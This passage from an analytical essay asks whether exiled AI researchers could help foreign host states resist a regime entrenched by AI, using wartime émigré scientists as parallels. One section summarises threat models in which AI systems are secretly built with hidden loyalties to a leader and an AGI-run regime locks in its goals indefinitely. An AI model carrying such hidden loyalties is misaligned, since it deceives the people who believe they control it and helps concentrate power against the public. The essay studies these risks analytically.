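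At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, to some 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Many research projects have parts that take that long. A trend this steep may not continue, and most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole. But METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness could shrink too.

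For now, the value of a researcher's knowledge probably depends on its kind. Skill at writing and debugging experiments is quickly losing value because AI agents can do much of that work. Knowledge of which approaches a leading company has tried, and which failed, should stay useful longer, at least until the next generation of models makes those approaches obsolete. A person can also carry such knowledge across a border without taking any files. Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists some help of this kind.

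Replacing researchers with AI would also make compute more important. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier AI agents at once. If agents could do good research, whoever controlled those chips would control most of the world's research labour. A few dozen talented exiles would then add much less to a host state's strength than the theorists who arrived in Britain and America in the 1930s did.

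### The falling cost of a given capability

One trend does favour small hosts. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, for example, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. This is much steeper than the average rate, which would have cut the cost about 47-fold in 18 months.

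Suppose a small host state spends a hundredth of what the leading developer spends, and its budget never grows. If the cost of a given level of capability falls 13-fold a year, after about 21 months the host can afford the level that the leader can afford today. But the leader benefits from the same fall in costs. If it also quadruples its spending every year, as Anthropic has done, it will by then be spending about 1,200 times as much as the host, up from 100 times.

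The calculation generously assumes that the host already has a model to use. Epoch AI's example concerns the cost of answering questions with an existing model, which is much less than the cost of developing one. A host without its own model can try to buy access from a company, which may refuse, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numerical parameters needed to run it. Once the host has downloaded such a model, nobody can easily take it back.

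Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, at least in some fields. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Z.ai had spent only $312 million in the first half of 2025. Even if it spent twice that over the full year, Anthropic spent over 15 times as much. This is some of the best evidence that a developer with modest resources can stay fairly close to the frontier. However, Z.ai has probably spent more since then, and open-weight models may be further behind in other fields.

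Followers may also depend on the leaders more than one would guess from their budgets. Developers in China and elsewhere can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Fried reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers breaking its rules, and that some outside experts think much of this came from distillation. If so, some of the followers' apparently cheap progress depends on the leader's expensive research, and a follower that lost access to the leader's models might fall further behind.

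How useful an older AI model remains depends on the task. A model that can translate documents or find flaws in old software is still useful after a better one appears. In a direct contest, such as defending a network against a stronger AI system, being a few months behind could be decisive. The Polish codebreakers lost most of their access to Enigma in such a contest.

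## Would a capable host remain after AI entrenchment?

Exiled researchers can help to resist a regime only if some state beyond its control is able to use what they know. The argument that no such state might exist after AI entrenchment has four steps:

1. Émigré scientists affected the balance of power in the 1940s because Britain and the United States put host resources behind their ideas.
2. A host that wanted to repeat this would need spare capacity, a motive, enough time and independence from the regime.
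3. AI entrenchment could deprive potential hosts of some or all of these.
4. If it did, exiles could keep their knowledge alive by teaching and writing, but they could not give anyone the capability to challenge the regime.

The wartime record suggests each of the four conditions. Britain had the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, but in 1943 it lacked the spare steel and labour for a full separation plant, which its experts also thought would come too late. The United States had plenty of capacity in 1939 but little motive, so uranium research got only $6,000. Britain's laboratory in Montreal lacked independence, since it stopped work when the United States withheld heavy water.

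The first step is easy to overstate. The émigrés probably sped up the bomb by months rather than making it possible, and they did little for radar. But the argument rests only on the weaker claim that what they achieved depended on their hosts. The literature on AI entrenchment is about governments and companies, so the parallels with the émigrés are inferences.

### How AI could entrench a regime

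Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. Whoever controlled the systems could make them loyal to one leader, or secretly build that loyalty into systems that other people thought they controlled.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), consider how long such a regime could last if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do. Dictators die, and their successors often change course, but a regime run by AGI could store exact copies of the systems that pursued its aims and use them to correct any drift. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years, provided it could defend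 itself against outside threats.

If neither a revolt nor the ruler's death could end the regime, foreign states would be the main remaining danger to it. A capable host would therefore matter even more than in 1933, and the regime would have good reason to make sure none existed. Whether it could would depend on how strong other states were and who ruled them.

| | One entrenched state with strong rivals | One state that has outgrown all others | Several entrenched regimes |
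|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Motive | Yes | Yes, though fear might outweigh it | Yes, but for the host's own ends |
| Time | Uncertain | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Independence | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, unless the regimes cooperate |
| Closest wartime episode | Britain and the United States, 1939–45 | The Polish codebreakers from late 1938 | The Soviet Union in the 1930s and 1940s |

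### One entrenched state with strong rivals

Nazi Germany faced countries that could together outspend it many times over. Exiles from an entrenched regime in a similar position would have somewhere to go.

Its rivals would also have a motive. The Week's *The artificial general intelligence dilemma* (2025) quotes a warning by former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would wrongly assume that rivals would accept "an enduring imbalance" instead of moving to prevent it. They were writing about how states might obstruct one another's AI projects, but a government that feared falling permanently behind would presumably also want its rival's best researchers. It would not need a scientist like Einstein to alert it, since a US congressional commission had already proposed a "Manhattan Project-style" programme on superintelligence.

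How much spare capacity remained elsewhere would depend on which state had become entrenched. If the United States had, all other countries combined would start with little more than a quarter of the AI compute added since 2022. If another country had, exiles could go to the United States, as émigré scientists did in the 1930s.

One objection to the whole argument is that an exile doesn't need to bring resources, because a good idea can be enough to redirect a rich state. Frisch and Peierls did this with a few pages of calculation. An exile could have a similar effect in AI by bringing many small hints about how to build advanced systems, and even one such hint can help a lot. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published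 a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer a question. According to the essay, the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

An exile could also tell a host where the regime was vulnerable. No country makes advanced chips entirely by itself, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could do without ASML's machines. A researcher who knew which foreign supplies the regime could not replace might help its rivals decide what to withhold. The objection is therefore right for this situation, but it assumes there is a rich state to redirect.

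### Twelve years and the pace of AI

Twelve years passed between the first dismissals and the atomic bomb. The émigrés needed much of that time to find jobs and gain officials' trust. Hans Bethe lost his post in 1933, received clearance for secret work in 1941 and took charge of theory at Los Alamos in 1943. The United States government moved much faster once Roosevelt had agreed to a larger programme, and tested a bomb less than four years later.

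In an undated paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast, with "a century of military science occurring every decade". At that pace, twelve years of progress would take about 14 months. By comparison, in January 1935, 21 months after the civil service law, nearly half of the Jewish academics whom Becker and colleagues traced were still in Germany. OpenAI's scenario is hypothetical, and the company has an interest in presenting AI as powerful, but even a threefold acceleration would reduce the twelve years to four.

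Construction is harder to speed up than research. Sytsma (2026), in a study for the American research organisation RAND titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. The United States had no plant for separating uranium in 1941 and could still build one in time. A future host that started building only after the exiles arrived might not finish in time, so it would need most of its compute in advance.

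Bethe's slow progress was partly due to policy, however. Britain made Otto Frisch a citizen within days when it wanted to send him to Los Alamos. A government in a hurry could give exiled AI researchers clearance and access to computers in their first week if it accepted the risk of admitting a spy.

### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect hosts to have far more time. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet rather than a superior species. *AGI is not a milestone*, their essay from the same spring, applies this view to rivalry between states.

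They first argue that no country can keep a lasting lead in building AI models, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and nobody can keep secrets among so many. They also argue that a lead in models would not quickly become a lead in power. Businesses have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise before a new technology raises output, which took decades with electricity and computing. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI because an atomic explosion had immediate effects and left no doubt that the project had succeeded, whereas the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately consequential.

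Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could produce a strategic surprise only if armed forces had integrated it into their capabilities. The Second World War supports this, since Gordon Welchman thought the Allies could not make full use of Enigma intelligence until late 1942.

If these sceptics are right, capable hosts will survive, but exiles will matter less. A state that can learn what it needs from published papers, rival products and ordinary hiring has little need of refugees, just as nobody in 1939 needed a refugee to tell them about fission. The émigrés made the most difference when they saw something their hosts had overlooked, as with the critical mass of pure uranium-235. Even with slow diffusion, a regime could still entrench itself at home, because a police state can use AI for surveillance without leading the world economy.

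AI has advanced a lot since the spring of 2025, and the sceptics have changed their emphasis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but still expect the pace to depend on human and organisational change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. Those who expect lasting dominance also put most weight on that possibility, so the two sides largely agree on what would decide the question.

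### One state that has outgrown all others

Forethought's essay asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world simply by growing faster. The country would not need to attack anyone. With AGI, it could turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots, which would then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the largest economy would grow fastest. The essay illustrates this with the formula

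Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose that the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and all other countries, trading as one bloc, have 40 per cent. By the time the leader's economy has grown tenfold, the bloc's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader has 86 per cent. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can hold only for a limited period. With ordinary growth at equal rates, the shares would stay at 60 and 40.

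A leader with less than half of world output could not do this alone, because the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the US share to about 70 per cent, and that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Hosts would have some protection if states outside the regime's control still produced most of the world's output and kept trading with one another, because those states could then outgrow the regime.

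Forethought thinks copying is the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world, because countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without repeating the research. Much of the necessary production would also take place abroad. For example, American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the leading country would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought doubts that the United States as it is now would do this, but thinks a small group that had seized power might.

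This makes Forethought's argument more relevant to exiles than it first appears. A government that researchers would want to flee is also the kind most likely to cut off potential hosts. Exiles themselves spread technology, so such a government would have another reason not to let them leave.

In a RAND study, Sytsma simulates two competing economies to test whether early leads last. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation by the follower counteracts these effects. Of 4,000 runs with different assumptions, about a fifth moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap kept growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

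Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to get there, as long as Bethe took to get from Tübingen to Los Alamos. But these shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, and any value above zero means that a lead in technology feeds its own growth. Five eighths of the runs therefore assumed some self-improvement from the start. With a range that made self-improvement unlikely, the same model would produce far fewer extreme results.

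The model is more useful for showing how a hundredfold gap would affect a host's spare capacity. If the leader invested a tenth of its income in hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that investment. No exile's idea could make up for that difference by ordinary means.

Sytsma also examined what happened if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's supply of advanced chips. Without self-improving AI, the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one, but with self-improving AI the figure fell to about 12 per cent. Acting earlier roughly doubled that lower figure. Exiles' advice would therefore be most useful while the regime's lead was still small, though governments might also find it hardest to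 believe then.

A host's independence would also be doubtful. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects countries without their own advanced AI to become customers of those that have it, "or worse", since a dominant power might want their land or a military base. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that such countries could permanently lose the ability to compete, though it expects reality to be more complicated than the most dramatic predictions. A dependent government might refuse to admit exiles, or hand them over, to keep access to the AI its economy ran on.

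The nearest wartime parallel is the Polish Cipher Bureau, which after December 1938 could no longer afford to use what it knew about Enigma and gave its methods to richer allies. If one state had outgrown all the others, there would be no richer ally to turn to. Exiles might still train students and build up a good university, as the émigrés in Istanbul did.

### What exiles could do with less

Exiles in a weak host state could still achieve some aims that require much less than the best AI model. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and a researcher who had helped build them could tell foreign governments what to look for before they bought any. This would take testimony and some testing, but no large data centre. Exiles could also help small states protect their communications, or publish an account of how the regime's surveillance worked. One person with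 the right information can sometimes achieve a lot, as Marian Rejewski did when he worked out the wiring of Enigma using papers from a spy.

These aims share a weakness, which is that the regime can respond. Germany shut the Poles out with routine improvements to Enigma, without knowing that they had been reading its messages. A regime that knew which researchers had left would know what to change.

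Cheaper AI would help in the same limited way. It could make life in a poor host state much better by improving medicine, teaching or administration, but the host would still be behind in a contest with the regime.

AI agents might also multiply what exiles can do instead of replacing them. An exile who knew which experiments were worth running could direct thousands of agents to run them. Suppose this knowledge doubled the results a host got from each unit of compute. A host with half as much compute as the regime would then match it, but a host with a hundredth as much would still be far behind, as if it had a fiftieth. So if agents do multiply what exiles can do, exiles will be most valuable to states that are already strong.

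### Several entrenched regimes

If several large states each became entrenched and remained rivals, all four conditions could hold. Each would have plenty of compute, want to weaken the others, and take no orders from abroad. A researcher who fled one might be very welcome in another.

The Soviet Union of the 1930s and 1940s is the closest precedent. It had industry, raw materials and eventually an urgent military motive, but it shot Fritz Noether and imprisoned Fritz Houtermans. After 1945 it got useful work out of German specialists, some of them coerced, and gave them little say in how it used the results. Exiles in such a state could shift power from one regime to another without making anyone freer, and might help their host entrench itself further. The four conditions are therefore enough to restore a capability that can oppose a particular regime, but they don't determine what the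 host will do with it.

Competing regimes can also cooperate, as when the Soviet police handed Houtermans to the Gestapo. Several entrenched rulers who all worried about losing researchers might agree to return one another's fugitives, and no exile would then be safe in any of their states.

It is unclear how long such a group of regimes could last. Forethought points out that if 51 of 100 equal powers could band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Each member would have reason to fear this, so it might keep its own researchers and computers, which would preserve several potential hosts. But Forethought thinks a common ideology, or commitments that AI made impossible to break, could hold a coalition together. For exiles, a permanent coalition would differ little from a single dominant state.

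Small countries might be able to host exiles by staying neutral between the rivals. Turkey and Sweden stayed out of the fighting in the Second World War, and both took in émigrés. A neutral state could offer them safety and a modest laboratory as long as the large powers valued its neutrality more than they wanted the people it sheltered.

### Whether the researchers could leave

All three situations assume that some researchers get out. The Nazis took power in 1933 but did not bar Jews from leaving Germany until October 1941. A regime that owed its power to AI would be unlikely to wait eight years, and it would have much better means of watching its researchers than the Gestapo did.

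Closing the border would not affect people who already had posts abroad, as John von Neumann did in 1933. If a regime closed its borders on the day it took power, its exiles would be people like him and a few who escaped illegally. They would know a great deal about the regime's AI as it was when they left, but their knowledge would become more outdated each month.

Defectors might eventually have nothing to bring to a host state. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human will hold important secrets. Leaks and human spying would then largely stop, because preventing AI systems from leaking would be much easier than silencing an entire industry. The reader thinks this could allow even a small country with a long enough head start to outgrow the rest of the world,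 unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

This informal argument assumes that AI can take over research completely and that a regime can trust its AI systems. Current models are still poor at choosing which research questions to pursue. But if AI does take over research completely, a host would gain most from researchers who left before AI took over their work, perhaps before it was obvious that they needed to leave.
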